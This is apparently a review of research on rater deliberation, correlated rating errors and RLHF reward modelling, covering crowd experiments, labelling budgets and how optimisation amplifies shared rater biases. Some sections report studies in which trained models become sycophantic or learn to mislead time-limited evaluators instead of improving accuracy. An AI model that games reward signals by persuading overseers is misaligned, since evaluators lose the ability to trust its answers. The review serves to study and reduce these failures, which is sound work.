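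Before the discussion, 41% of people got the price right and 12% got the Linda question right, so both puzzles were misleading items. The correct answer had a majority in only two of the 13 groups that worked on them. After the discussion, it had a majority in all 13, and the share of correct answers had risen to 91% for the price and 84% for the Linda question.

This is the most encouraging result for deliberation, but puzzles suit deliberation unusually well because anyone who sees the solution can prove it to someone else. A rater who only remembers that Rome never ruled Berlin would have to look it up to prove it, and may lose the argument to someone more confident.

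### When people only become more alike

Discussion helped less reliably on the two factual questions in the same experiment. Nearly everyone guessed too low when asked how many lifts the Empire State Building has, and the average moved towards the truth after discussion in all six groups. When asked how many goals players scored at the 2010 World Cup, individuals became much more accurate after discussion, but the average improved in two groups and got worse in the other two.

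An identity explains how individuals can improve while their average does not:

(average − truth)² = mean of (estimate − truth)² − mean of (estimate − average)².

The squared error of a group's average estimate equals the average squared error of the individual estimates minus their variance. Suppose the true value is 40 and two people estimate 30 and 70. Their average is 50, which has a squared error of 100. The individual squared errors average 500, and the variance is 400. If both people then settle on 50, the average individual squared error falls to 100 and the variance falls to zero, so the squared error of the group's average is still 100.

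*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment with 144 students in Zurich. In groups of 12, the students answered six factual questions five times each and earned money for accuracy. On some questions they saw the others' estimates, or the average, between rounds, but they could never talk to each other. Seeing this information greatly reduced the diversity of their estimates without significantly reducing the group's error, and it made the students more confident. A developer who let raters see each other's scores could therefore get more agreement and confidence with no gain in accuracy.

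The Zurich students exchanged numbers without giving reasons, which may explain why they gained less than the groups in Buenos Aires. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) offer another explanation in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that groups were more likely to benefit from interaction if the first estimates included a long tail of very high guesses. Such guesses can make a plain average far too high. When Lorenz and colleagues asked how many murders Switzerland had recorded in 2006, the first answers averaged 838, but the correct number was 198. Interaction gives some members more weight than others, which limits the effect of a few absurd guesses.

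This benefit would largely disappear in preference rating, because nobody can give an absurdly high answer when the only options are A and B. Any benefit from discussion would then have to come from the facts and arguments it brings out.

### More competent and more alike

Discussion can make each rater more likely to be right, but it can also make it more likely that all of them are wrong together. This is Dietrich and Spiekermann's tension between competence and independence. In their working paper *Jury Theorems* (2016), they point out that whatever people tell each other becomes part of the evidence on the item. People's votes can still be independent given that evidence, and better information ideally makes them more competent. But if everyone hears the same persuasive falsehood, everyone's competence on that item falls at once.

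In a model by Dietrich, each person's opinion rests on the sources they can access. Suppose five raters each consult a different source, and each source is right 70% of the time. The majority verdict is then right 84% of the time. If the raters first share what their sources told them, they all reach the same verdict, but it is still right 84% of the time, so the discussion doesn't improve accuracy.

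Now suppose that three of the five have read the same web page about Berlin. Those three form a majority, so the vote matches the page and is right 70% of the time. If the raters discover the overlap through discussion, they can count the page once and go with the majority of their three distinct sources, which is right 78% of the time. Discussion can therefore correct for shared evidence that a vote counts several times.

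Holding several separate discussions preserves more independence than holding one. Suppose talking raises the error correlation between two people to 0.9, while people who never meet have a correlation of 0.1. By the effective-number formula, twenty people in one discussion are equivalent to 1.1 independent judges, and twenty people in four groups of five are equivalent to 3.3. Five people, each from a different group, are equivalent to 3.6, more than the twenty people in either arrangement. This fits another result from Buenos Aires, where five revised answers from five different groups had less error on average than all the first answers combined.

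But small groups may lack anyone who knows the answer. If 12% of people can solve the puzzle about Linda, a group of five has no solver 53% of the time. Unless groups without a solver can work out the answer together, most groups of five will get it wrong, and so will a majority vote of many such groups. A group of 60 almost certainly includes a solver. The best group size therefore depends on how many people have the relevant knowledge, and more people can have it if they are able to look things up.

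### Moral questions without an answer key

Mercier and Landemore (2012) argue that results on logical problems partly carry over to political questions, such as whether to raise the retirement age. This claim is plausible where a disagreement depends on facts or faulty reasoning. The claim is harder to test where people disagree about values, because there are no agreed answers for checking whether discussion has improved their judgments.

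The science festival also included two ethical problems, one about how much compensation someone should get for losing a little finger at work. Discussion affected the answers no more than thinking alone did, but Mercier and Claidière warn against drawing strong conclusions from this result.

Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019), in *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, ran a much larger test on 3,288 people in Buenos Aires and 582 in Vancouver. People rated how acceptable an action was from 0 to 10, then had up to two minutes to try to agree on a rating in groups of three. In one scenario, parents smother a crying baby so that soldiers won't find and kill the whole family. In Buenos Aires, people then rated the actions again alone.

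People whose first ratings were at one end of their group's range changed their minds 45.5% of the time after discussion. In a control group of 98 students who gave two ratings without talking, only 12.8% did. Yet the average rating in Buenos Aires moved by no more than 0.7 points on any scenario, because many of the changes cancelled out. Ratings became slightly more spread out on three of the four scenarios, so the crowd did not converge on a common view.

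Groups were more likely to reach consensus when they had a confident member with a middling opinion, and members with middling opinions had the most influence on the shared rating. Navajas and colleagues see this as mediation. Such a compromise may be useful, but it doesn't show that the group has found the better moral judgment. A lack of agreement wouldn't show that deliberation had failed either, since people may understand a question better and still disagree.

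Deliberation could be said to improve a rating if it brings the rating closer to what the person really prefers, a standard that needs no moral facts. It does assume that people can be mistaken about their own preferences, an idea Dietrich and Spiekermann discuss. Researchers could partly test whether deliberation meets this standard by asking people weeks later whether they stand by their quick or their deliberated answer.

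### How many people a panel needs

Critics of deliberation also object that a small panel represents few people's values. The moral ratings from Buenos Aires allow a rough calculation. Suppose a developer wants to know the average rating that a whole population would give after discussion. A huge quick crowd misses it by the amount that discussion shifts the average. A panel that has deliberated misses it by chance, typically by the spread of ratings divided by the square root of the panel's size. The two errors are equal when

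panel size = (spread / shift)².

| Scenario | Average before | Average after | Spread after | Panel size needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incest between siblings | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.4 | about 24 |
| Smothering the baby | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.5 | about 49 |
| Abortion at 20 weeks | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 | about 200 |
| Deleting an AI that asks not to be deleted | 6.6 | 6.8 | 3.7 | about 340 |

The published averages are rounded, so the larger panel sizes are very approximate. Deliberating together also makes people's judgments more alike, so a panel needs more members. Still, a panel of 12 would typically be off by 1.0 to 1.2 points on these scenarios, a larger error than the quick crowd makes on any of them.

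The objection is serious for questions of value, where a large quick crowd may be the better choice. Longer deliberation with new facts could change this. If it shifted the average by two points, even a panel of four would be about as accurate as the crowd. The objection is much weaker for factual questions, such as whether Rome ruled Berlin, because the answers don't depend on whose values the panel represents.

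### Rationalising, polarising and persuading

People may also use extra time to defend a first impression instead of testing it. In an interview with ProSocial World (2018), the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber say that most people never correct their mistaken intuition about puzzles like the one about the baguette. The crowd in Buenos Aires gained little from a second try on questions it had not discussed, which also suggests that thinking longer alone often isn't worth the extra time. But people did improve while working alone after Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues taught them to break problems into parts, so a good method can help even without a partner. In a discussion, someone may challenge a bad argument, but this offers less protection if everyone in the group starts with the same impression.

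Whether discussion makes groups more extreme depends on who is in them. In the moral debates, the group's average moved away from the middle of the scale 41.1% of the time and towards it 42.5% of the time, and the moves towards the middle were larger. Lopsided groups that reached consensus were less likely to become moderate. For example, if three people start at 0, 9 and 10, their average is 6.3, but the middle member, who tends to have the most influence, is at 9, so the group will probably move further from the middle of the scale. Opposite shifts cancel across many groups. But if most raters lean the same way, the shifts add up to a shared error, so keeping the groups separate only helps if the pool of raters is varied.

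The evidence on whether articulate people dominate is mixed. In the chatrooms, each of the four members contributed about a quarter of the messages, regardless of their initial accuracy or confidence, but this doesn't guarantee that they had equal influence. When Navajas and colleagues asked the 100 students in their follow-up how their groups had reached agreement, following whoever sounded most confident ranked second, after sharing arguments. Separate groups limit how far one persuasive person's influence can spread. If twenty people meet in four groups of five instead of all together, a speaker who sways everyone present decides a quarter of the result instead of all of it.

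## Which rating errors a reward model learns

Votes, panels and discussions need several people to judge the same item. Many preference datasets have only one label per pair, so no vote takes place. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes the assumption behind this practice, which is that one label per pair is enough if labels from different people and settings are interchangeable. The reward model still averages labels, but across different pairs whose answers share features.

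### Averaging across pairs

The two answers about Berlin might appear once in a training set, with one label. Thousands of other pairs compare a confident answer with a cautious one, or a long answer with a short one. HH-RLHF, a public collection of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, has 160,800 training pairs. If confident answers win more often than their other qualities can explain, training raises the reward for a confident tone, so every confident answer scores higher, including the one about "Berlinium".

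This pooling is easiest to see in a linear reward model, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) fits such a model to HH-RLHF with 50 features. Its largest positive weights include 0.28 for educational content and 0.21 for clear, distinct sections. In a second dataset, the feature for longer, more detailed answers has a weight of 0.17. Clear sections may well make an answer better, so a positive weight doesn't prove that raters were biased. Most reward models are neural networks that find their own features, but they also score new answers by their similarities to answers in the training pairs.

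A reward model learns a rating error when the error correlates with a feature of the answers. Accidental clicks favour confident answers about as often as cautious ones, so over many pairs they cancel out. If raters trust confident answers too much, the error favours the more confident answer in every pair where the answers differ in confidence, and the reward model learns to treat confidence as part of what people want.

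### Random flips

Let p be the probability that a careful rater would prefer answer A to answer B, and suppose that slips of attention reverse each label with probability e. A recorded vote for A is then either a correct vote for A or a reversed vote for B, so its probability is

(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p.

The recorded preference minus one half equals (1 − 2e)(p − ½), where p is the careful preference and e is the rate at which ratings are flipped. As long as e is below one half, the recorded preference stays on the same side of one half as the careful one. For instance, if p = 80% and e = 20%, the recorded preference is 68%. The reward gap shrinks from 1.39 points to 0.75, but the better answer keeps the higher reward.

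Because of these slips, the developer needs more data. For pairs near 50%, reaching the same precision with an error rate of e takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels, which is 2.8 times as many at an error rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%.

Wu tested the effect on two small reward models by randomly reversing up to half of HH-RLHF's labels. With 30% reversed, the smaller model's accuracy on unseen pairs fell by only 4.5 percentage points. The average reward gap between preferred and rejected answers halved with about 16% of labels wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one, whereas the formula predicts 25% for close pairs.

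Random flips did some harm that the formula leaves out. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed. Even a model trained with half the labels reversed, which leaves no information about quality, tended to score longer answers higher. Networks seem to rely more on length when the labels are less informative, so random error can make a surface feature count for more even if raters don't prefer it.

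Wu also reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, which nearly destroyed the signal. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. Wu takes this as a warning, because judges are most easily swayed on close pairs. But raters who guessed would get only about half of the close pairs wrong, whereas Wu reversed all of them. The experiment therefore shows the effect of close pairs that are misleading, which is worse than the effect of pairs that are just hard.

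### A shared liking for a feature

Now let v be an answer's value on considered judgment, and let f measure how confident it sounds. If raters choose as though each answer were worth v + bf, where b is their shared liking for confidence, the Bradley-Terry formula gives

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ((v_A − v_B) + b(f_A − f_B)).

The learned reward converges on the one that best fits these choices, r = v + bf, where v is the true value, b is the bias and f is the feature. Any constant added to r cancels in every comparison.

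More data makes the estimate of b more precise but doesn't bring it closer to zero. Similarly, more quick ratings narrow the confidence interval around a wrong average without correcting the average.

If raters differ in b, how much they favor confident answers, the reward model learns something close to the average, so opposite preferences largely cancel.

Suppose a right answer is worth one point more than a wrong one, and raters' liking for a confident tone adds 1.5 points.

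| Answer | Considered value | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right and confident | 1 | 2.5 |
| Wrong and confident | 0 | 1.5 |
| Right and hedged | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and hedged | 0 | 0 |

A language model asked who founded Berlin might reply that the city grew out of a medieval settlement whose exact beginnings are uncertain. This hedged answer is right, but it scores half a point lower than a confident, false story about the Celts and the Romans. That gap corresponds to 62% of quick raters choosing the wrong answer. If a fifth of the labels were also reversed at random, the recorded share would drop to 57%, which is still a majority for the wrong answer.

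In this example, the reward model still scores a correct answer above an equally confident wrong one, and it gives its highest score to an answer that is both correct and confident. The shared error causes harm when the model being trained can't reliably produce the correct answer, because a confident guess then scores higher than a hedged answer.

### How optimisation magnifies the error

Training against the reward makes high-scoring answers more common. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses a standard result for the ideal end point of this training. Each answer's original frequency is multiplied by e^(βr), and the frequencies are then rescaled to sum to one. Here r is the answer's reward and β is the optimisation pressure, which is higher when the penalty for drifting from the starting model is weaker.

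The table applies this to a model that at first gives the confident wrong answer 20% of the time and the hedged right answer 80% of the time. It compares three sets of labels: careful labels, careful labels with 20% reversed at random, and labels from raters who share the preference for confident answers.

| Pressure β | Wrong answers, careful labels | Wrong answers, random flips | Wrong answers, shared liking |
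|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 8% | 12% | 29% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 65% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 97% |

Randomly flipped ratings slow the model's improvement, but the developer can compensate by optimising harder. When raters share a bias, optimising harder makes the model worse. A preference held by 62% of raters becomes a behaviour the model shows 97% of the time.

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. If the confident wrong answer has the higher reward, the model gives it whenever it appears in at least one draw, which happens 59% of the time with four draws and 97% with sixteen. A lead of 0.1 points does as much harm as a lead of two, because only the ranking of the rewards affects which answer is kept.

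Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this for any behaviour a model might show. Under weak optimisation, the behaviour becomes more common if it goes with higher reward among the starting model's own answers. When a prompt's answers either show the behaviour or don't, the change is roughly

β × q(1 − q) × (average reward with the behaviour − average reward without it),

where q is how often the starting model shows it. The factor q(1 − q) is close to zero if the model almost never shows the behaviour. A language model that firmly knows Berlin's history therefore has little to lose from a reward for bluffing about it, at least while the pressure stays low.

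One analysis of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief, found that the learned reward favours agreement over correction on average if raters do. The raters' average is taken over the log-odds of preferring agreement, not over votes. If 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer on nine pairs, and only 1% do on a tenth, most votes go to agreement but the average reward still favours correction. A few blatant errors that nearly all raters catch can therefore outweigh many pairs on which raters slightly favour agreement.

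In their experiments, they added a user's mistaken suggestion to factual questions, had a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. With best-of-n selection, sycophancy became more common on those prompts as n grew, and rarer on the rest. These results are good evidence for the account of optimisation, but they don't show that the reward models' preference came from particular raters or from haste.

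Developers can subtract a penalty from the reward of answers with the unwanted feature. In the Berlin example, a penalty of half a point for confident wrong answers would stop optimisation from making them more common, but would leave them at 20%. Developers also have to know which feature to penalise and be able to detect it, and a penalty on confidence alone would also lower the reward of confident right answers.

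### Whether raters share such likings

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) gave evidence that raters overvalue confidence. The researchers used hidden instructions to make language models write assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers then marked errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a subset of 300 examples for each type of error. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. They thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers written without special instructions, while the researchers found fewer.

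The researchers suspect that cautious answers had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. They also acknowledge that their labels aren't an unbiased standard. Still, the result is close to the worked example, in which an accurate answer loses its lead because of hedging.

Hosking and colleagues also tested which kinds of error lowered a different group's overall quality scores. Refusing to answer lowered them most, and factual errors lowered them much less. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality, although good answers may sound more assertive. A review, *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), likewise concludes that choosing between two answers tends to favour assertive ones.

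Some surface features seem to have little influence. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that being the chosen answer has a correlation of about 0.02 with positive sentiment and −0.01 with markers of politeness. Near-zero correlations could hide opposite effects in different contexts, but these suggest that not every pleasant feature of an answer biases ratings.

Raters may also share errors because they read the same parts of an answer. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had three people judge each of 1,000 preference pairs, with the text blurred until they uncovered it with a mouse. The raters skipped the later parts of answers more often than the earlier parts. If most raters stop before the end, a false statement in the last paragraph lowers an answer's rating less than the same statement in the first, and a reward model can learn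 to penalize late errors less.

Longer reading times were associated with lower agreement between raters. People who set their own pace take longer over close pairs, so this doesn't show that reading longer made their judgment worse. Raters who reread part of a pair agreed with each other more.

### Inconsistency that leans one way

Ghafouri and colleagues examined whether raters' inconsistency was systematic. Some of it looks like random error. One person rated the same exchange, "Hello" and a friendly greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Such variation has no obvious connection to any feature, so a reward model would largely average it out.

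Other results look more like shared error. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the raters scored prompts as less harmful than the more consistent half did, by 13 points out of 100. In simulated panels of five, removing the inconsistent raters flipped 18.6% of majority harm labels. According to counts in an appendix, the majority changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent raters took part and on 11 when only the less consistent ones did, compared with panels from the whole pool.

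The inconsistency measure compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme with how much they vary across random sets of that person's ratings. Prompts on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are, so someone who carefully separates mild requests from dangerous ones may count as inconsistent. The 13-point difference also doesn't show which group was right.

A rater who takes 13 points off every harm score still ranks all answers in the same order. This leniency would change a reward model trained on preference pairs only if it were greater for some kinds of answer than for others. In PluriHarms, one rater gave a request to override a reactor's safety systems a harm score of 100 in one wording and 0 in a more technical one. If many raters let technical language reassure them like this, a reward model would learn to treat such language as a sign of safety.

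### Raters who don't notice a swapped choice

Wu also tested whether raters notice when their choice has been switched. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of answers. After some choices, they had to explain their preference. On four of these occasions, the screen showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to point out the switch 91% of the time. In 21% of cases, their explanation drew on the text of the rejected answer, as when one person praised a factually wrong answer for being specific and accurate.

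People made their original choices before the switch, so this doesn't show that those choices were errors. In another 35% of cases, the explanation matched the person's original choice, so some preferences persisted even though the person didn't object to the switch. Ordinary rating also doesn't involve swapped answers. The experiment mainly casts doubt on using explanations as a quality check, since a fluent explanation is poor evidence that the rater had a firm reason for the choice.

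Participants in the same experiment agreed with HH-RLHF's existing labels only 56% of the time, a less striking result that may matter more. If every pair has a right answer and the two sets of labels err independently at the same rate, that rate is about a third. The true rate could be higher if the two sets share errors, since shared errors raise agreement, or lower if some disagreements reflect differences in taste rather than mistakes.

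### Evaluators with a time limit

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared how often people accepted a model's wrong answers before and after the model was trained with RLHF. The answers were difficult to judge, and evaluators had only three minutes to decide whether the model had answered a question about a long passage correctly, or ten minutes to decide whether a program worked.

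| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward from raters without a time limit | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, reward from public votes between chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, so they appeared to have learned to persuade evaluators instead. Rushed training ratings can't be the main explanation, because the effect was as large for the reward model trained on ratings without a time limit. All the evaluators in the final test had a time limit, so the experiment didn't measure how many more errors they would have caught with an extra half hour.

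*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a 2026 re-analysis from ICLR Blogposts, found serious faults in the original set-up. On the passage questions, the reward models received the question and the argument but not the passage. The language model received so little of the passage that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from it. When the re-analysis supplied the full passages in one of the three set-ups and used a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the apparent persuasion of the reward model disappeared.

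Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is realistic, since people short of time can't check a long text either. The re-analysis didn't repeat the tests on people, so nobody knows how the improved model would have affected them. The original figures are therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. Together, the two studies do show why a reward model needs access to the facts, because without the passage it can't learn to reward correctness, only how convincing an argument sounds.

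### Raters' emotional state

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that raters under lasting strain, for example from reading about violence or abuse, come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. This would be another source of shared error, but no one has yet tested the hypothesis.

One of its calculations shows how a small shift could matter. Suppose that a fifth of labels come from strained raters, and that strain makes these raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. On an evenly balanced pair, support for that answer rises from 50% to 53%, which adds 0.12 points to the reward gap. At an optimisation pressure of 10, this multiplies the model's odds of giving the comforting answer rather than the other one by about 3.3. The raters' errors don't have to be correlated, as long as they lean the same way on average.

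The evidence that working with distressing material causes strain comes mostly from content moderators, and no study has shown that strain changes preference labels. If strain does lead raters to prefer comforting answers, that preference should grow with their exposure to distressing material, and the trained model should become warmer mainly on prompts about distress or loneliness. Testing the effect of exposure would require companies' records of who rated what.

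### Pairs with a clear winner

Defenders of quick ratings can reply that on many pairs one answer is so plainly better that a liking for style can't change which one is ranked higher. If a confident tone is worth 1.5 points, it reverses the order only when the better answer leads by less than 1.5 points, so any answer that more than 82% of careful raters would choose still ranks first.

*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) gives some idea of how common such pairs are. Two of 33 trained graduate students judged each of 720 pairs from HH-RLHF. The two students strongly disagreed on 13% of pairs. On the rest, they chose opposite answers 7% of the time and made exactly the same choice 67% of the time, because one of them often had no preference.

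That is encouraging, but removing the pairs on which people disagree will always raise agreement among the rest. Agreement also can't reveal an error that both students made. Few pairs were ambiguous in every format. Those that divided people who compared two answers were mostly different from those that divided people who scored each answer separately, so a developer can't reliably identify the clear pairs from a single round of ratings.

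The larger problem comes after labelling, when a reward model trained mostly on clear pairs has to rank close ones. Best-of-n sampling and PPO compare answers from the same language model, which are often similar in quality. When the quality gap is small, even a slight bias toward confidence or length can decide which answer wins. The defence works better for ruling out bad answers than for choosing among good ones. It also works better if raters ignore style when an answer has an obvious fault, since the reward model then learns a smaller bias.

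### Whether haste causes these errors

None of these studies randomly gave some raters more time than others. Wen and colleagues gave every rater the same time limit, and de Langis and colleagues recorded reading times without controlling them. Hosking and colleagues come closest to comparing quick and deliberated judgments, but the researchers who checked the answers differed from the crowdworkers in expertise and motivation as well as care. Hosking and colleagues' study is good evidence of a shared error in crowdworkers' ratings. The data on inconsistency and swapped choices show that ratings can be unstable, but the cause could be haste, indifference or an unclear question.

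A developer could test this directly by randomly assigning raters to two groups that judge the same preference pairs. One group would get about 40 seconds per pair, and the other would get ten minutes and a search engine. The developer would then train a reward model on each group's labels and compare the weights on tone, length and factual accuracy. If haste only added random error, the quick group's weights would all be smaller by about the same proportion. If haste led raters to make the same errors, the weight on tone or length would be larger relative to the weight on accuracy.

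Such a test could be fairly small, because every pair in which the answers differ on a feature helps to estimate that feature's weight. With about 900 suitable pairs per group, a developer would have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.3-point difference in how much the two groups value a confident tone.

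## Dividing a labelling budget between quick and deliberated judgments

A developer with a fixed budget can buy many quick ratings or a few deliberated judgments. Which gives the smaller error depends on their prices, how much accuracy the extra time adds, and how strongly the quick raters' errors are correlated.

### The break-even correlation

Suppose a deliberated judgment costs ten times as much as a quick one, and the developer can afford either 40 quick ratings or 4 deliberated judgments of a single answer. Set the error variance of one quick rating at 1. Let a deliberated judgment have an error variance of 0.36, so its typical error is 60% as large, and let two deliberators' errors have a correlation of 0.1. By the formula for averages of correlated errors, the average of four deliberated judgments has a variance of

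0.36 × (0.1 + 0.9/4) = 0.117,

and the average of 40 quick ratings has a variance of

ρ + (1 − ρ)/40.

The quick raters' average and the deliberators' average have equal variance when the correlation between quick raters' errors, ρ, is 0.094. If those errors were independent, the variance of the quick raters' average would be 0.025, less than a quarter of the deliberators'. At a correlation of 0.2, it would be 0.22, nearly twice the deliberators'.

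More generally, let the budget per item buy n quick ratings, and let a deliberated judgment cost k times as much as a quick one. With the same variances as before, quick ratings have the smaller error if their correlation is below

(0.036n + 0.324k − 1) / (n − 1).

| Budget per item, in quick ratings | Price ratio 5 | Price ratio 10 | Price ratio 20 | Price ratio 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
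| 200 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The price ratio matters a great deal when the budget per item is small, but hardly matters when the budget is large, because the developer can then average away the random error in either kind of judgment. Only the shared errors remain to compare, so the break-even correlation falls towards 0.036, the deliberators' own shared error (0.1 × 0.36).

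Actual price ratios vary widely. Half an hour of an AlpacaFarm worker's time would cost 42 times as much as one quick rating, but a fact-checked Skywork label cost less than three times as much. If Skywork labels were as accurate as the deliberated judgments in the example, quick ratings would need a correlation of 0.04 or less to be the better choice at any budget. Kohli's estimates for human annotators were 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16, which leave out errors that most people share. At a price ratio of 10 and a budget of 40 quick ratings, only the lowest estimate is below the threshold, whereas all three are below it at a price ratio of 40.

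The assumed benefit of deliberation matters just as much. Volunteers in the study by Evans and colleagues gained little accuracy from several more minutes of thought. If extra time lowered the error variance only from 1 to 0.9, the break-even correlation in the first example would rise from 0.09 to 0.27.

### Using both kinds of judgment on one item

The developer can also split the budget between the two kinds of judgment. Suppose quick raters' errors have a correlation of 0.2, so that the average of four deliberated judgments has a lower variance (0.117) than the average of 40 quick ratings (0.22). Three deliberated judgments plus ten quick ratings cost the same as either option. If the two groups' errors are independent of each other, the best weighted average gives the deliberators about two thirds of the weight and has a variance of 0.095.

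But people who check their facts may keep some of the preconceptions they would have had in a hurry. If the shared errors of the two groups were perfectly correlated, the variance of the best weighted average would be 0.130, and the developer should have bought only deliberated judgments.

Pooling all the judgments with equal weight is riskier. Suppose the developer has one deliberated judgment with an error variance of 0.36, and the quick raters' errors have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging in one quick rating lowers the variance to 0.34, a second raises it to 0.37, and a very large number raises it to 0.5. *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) proves a similar result for estimating, from past records, how well a new decision rule would have worked. As a developer adds biased annotations, the error tends towards a floor set by the bias. In some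 cases it is best to add a limited number of annotations, and in others none.

### More pairs or more raters per pair

So far the whole budget has gone to one item. Developers training a reward model usually spend each additional rating on a new pair instead.

Suppose a developer wants a reward model to learn that citing a source makes an answer only slightly more likely to be the better one. By the earlier formula for random flips, a label that is right with probability a supplies (2a − 1)² units of information. A rater who is right 65% of the time supplies 0.09 units, and a majority of three such raters, who are right 71.8% of the time, supplies 0.19. Three labels on one pair are thus worth about 2.1 labels on separate pairs, so the developer learns more by labelling three pairs once each. Three labels per pair would be better only if producing a pair cost more than about 0.8 times as much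 as labelling it once. Language models can write new answers for a cent or two, so labelling each pair once is usually better.

Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data*, reach the same conclusion for classifiers trained on crowdworkers' labels. For a fixed total number of labels, their upper bound on the classifier's excess error is proportional to

√r / (1 − 2β),

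where r is the number of labels per item and β is the average probability that their method still gives to the wrong answer after seeing those labels. More labels per item reduce β but raise √r, because they leave fewer items. For workers who are right 82.5% of the time, the expression is 2.37 with one label per item and 2.38 with two. From that accuracy upwards, labelling each item once gives the best guarantee.

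Careless workers are hard to spot when nobody else labels the same items. Khetan and colleagues train a model on the raw labels, rate each worker by how often their labels match the model's predictions, then retrain the model with more weight on the reliable workers' labels. In a test with 50,000 photographs in ten classes, a fifth of the simulated workers were always right and the rest guessed. The average label was right only 28% of the time, far below the accuracy the proof requires, yet labelling each photograph once still gave the lowest error. The same was true with 1.2 million simulated labels on a larger photograph collection, and with 35,000 real labels from MS-COCO, a collection of pictures in which people had marked the objects.

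The proof assumes that a worker's chance of error depends on the worker and on the correct answer, but not on the item. For preference pairs, a rater who is wrong 35% of the time would be equally likely to be wrong on every pair, so no pair would be misleading. Khetan and colleagues say they left out differences in item difficulty for simplicity.

The assumption matters for the method as well as the proof. If most raters overvalue confident answers, a model trained on their labels will too. A rater who looks up the history of Berlin and rejects the "Berlinium" answer will then disagree with the model, and the method will count that rater as unreliable.

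With all nine real labels per picture, the best method scored 0.451 on a measure that penalises both missed objects and false alarms, while a model trained on the official final labels scored 0.512. Nine independent votes should have removed most random mistakes, so many workers may have missed the same objects.

#### Rating a finished model

When developers measure a model's quality instead of training one, the best number of raters per item depends on what they want to know. For an average score, the variance is

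(variance between items + variance between raters / K) / N,

with N items and K raters for each. If items have a variance of 1 and raters a variance of 4, then 1,000 items rated once give a variance of 0.005, and 100 items rated ten times give 0.014. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) confirms the advantage of more items: rating a set of documents once ranked systems more consistently than rating half as many documents twice.

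A single rating can't show how far people disagree about an item, though. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated comparisons between two models using the patterns of disagreement in five sets of human labels, on subjects such as toxicity and chatbot safety. In every set, 1,000 labels or fewer were enough for a reliable comparison on at least one measure, but this almost always took more than ten raters per item. Measures that compare the whole spread of opinion benefited most from extra raters. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) likewise found cases where as many as 100 ratings per item gave more reproducible results than fewer.

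These figures may still be too low, because the same person usually rates many items and brings the same habits to each. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for this, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on the chatbot safety data and from 9 to 20 on the toxicity data.

Spreading votes over more items also works better when the aim is to predict how a panel will vote across many items. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tested this on three collections of conversations labelled for emotion. A second extra vote on an item improved the forecast by about a third as much as the first. Spreading a fixed budget over more items gave better forecasts at all 15 budgets tested, and significantly better ones at 14.

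### More time for each rating

If rating errors are random, deliberation has to improve accuracy a lot to justify its price. By the same measure as before, a deliberated label that is right 95% of the time is worth nine quick labels that are right 65% of the time. If the deliberated label costs ten times as much, it is slightly worse value, and it would be better value only if quick raters were wrong more than 36% of the time.

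Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, varied label quality and quantity separately. They used an existing reward model in place of human raters and added enough noise to make between 5% and 38% of 40,000 labels wrong. In other runs, they fixed the noise level and varied the number of labels from 5,000 to 40,000. They measured how much the reward models trained on these labels improved the answers chosen by best-of-n sampling. The standard Bradley-Terry model did best when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. With more errors, performance fell less for a simpler classifier, which predicts whether an answer will win its comparison from that answer alone. The classifier also improved more consistently with extra labels.

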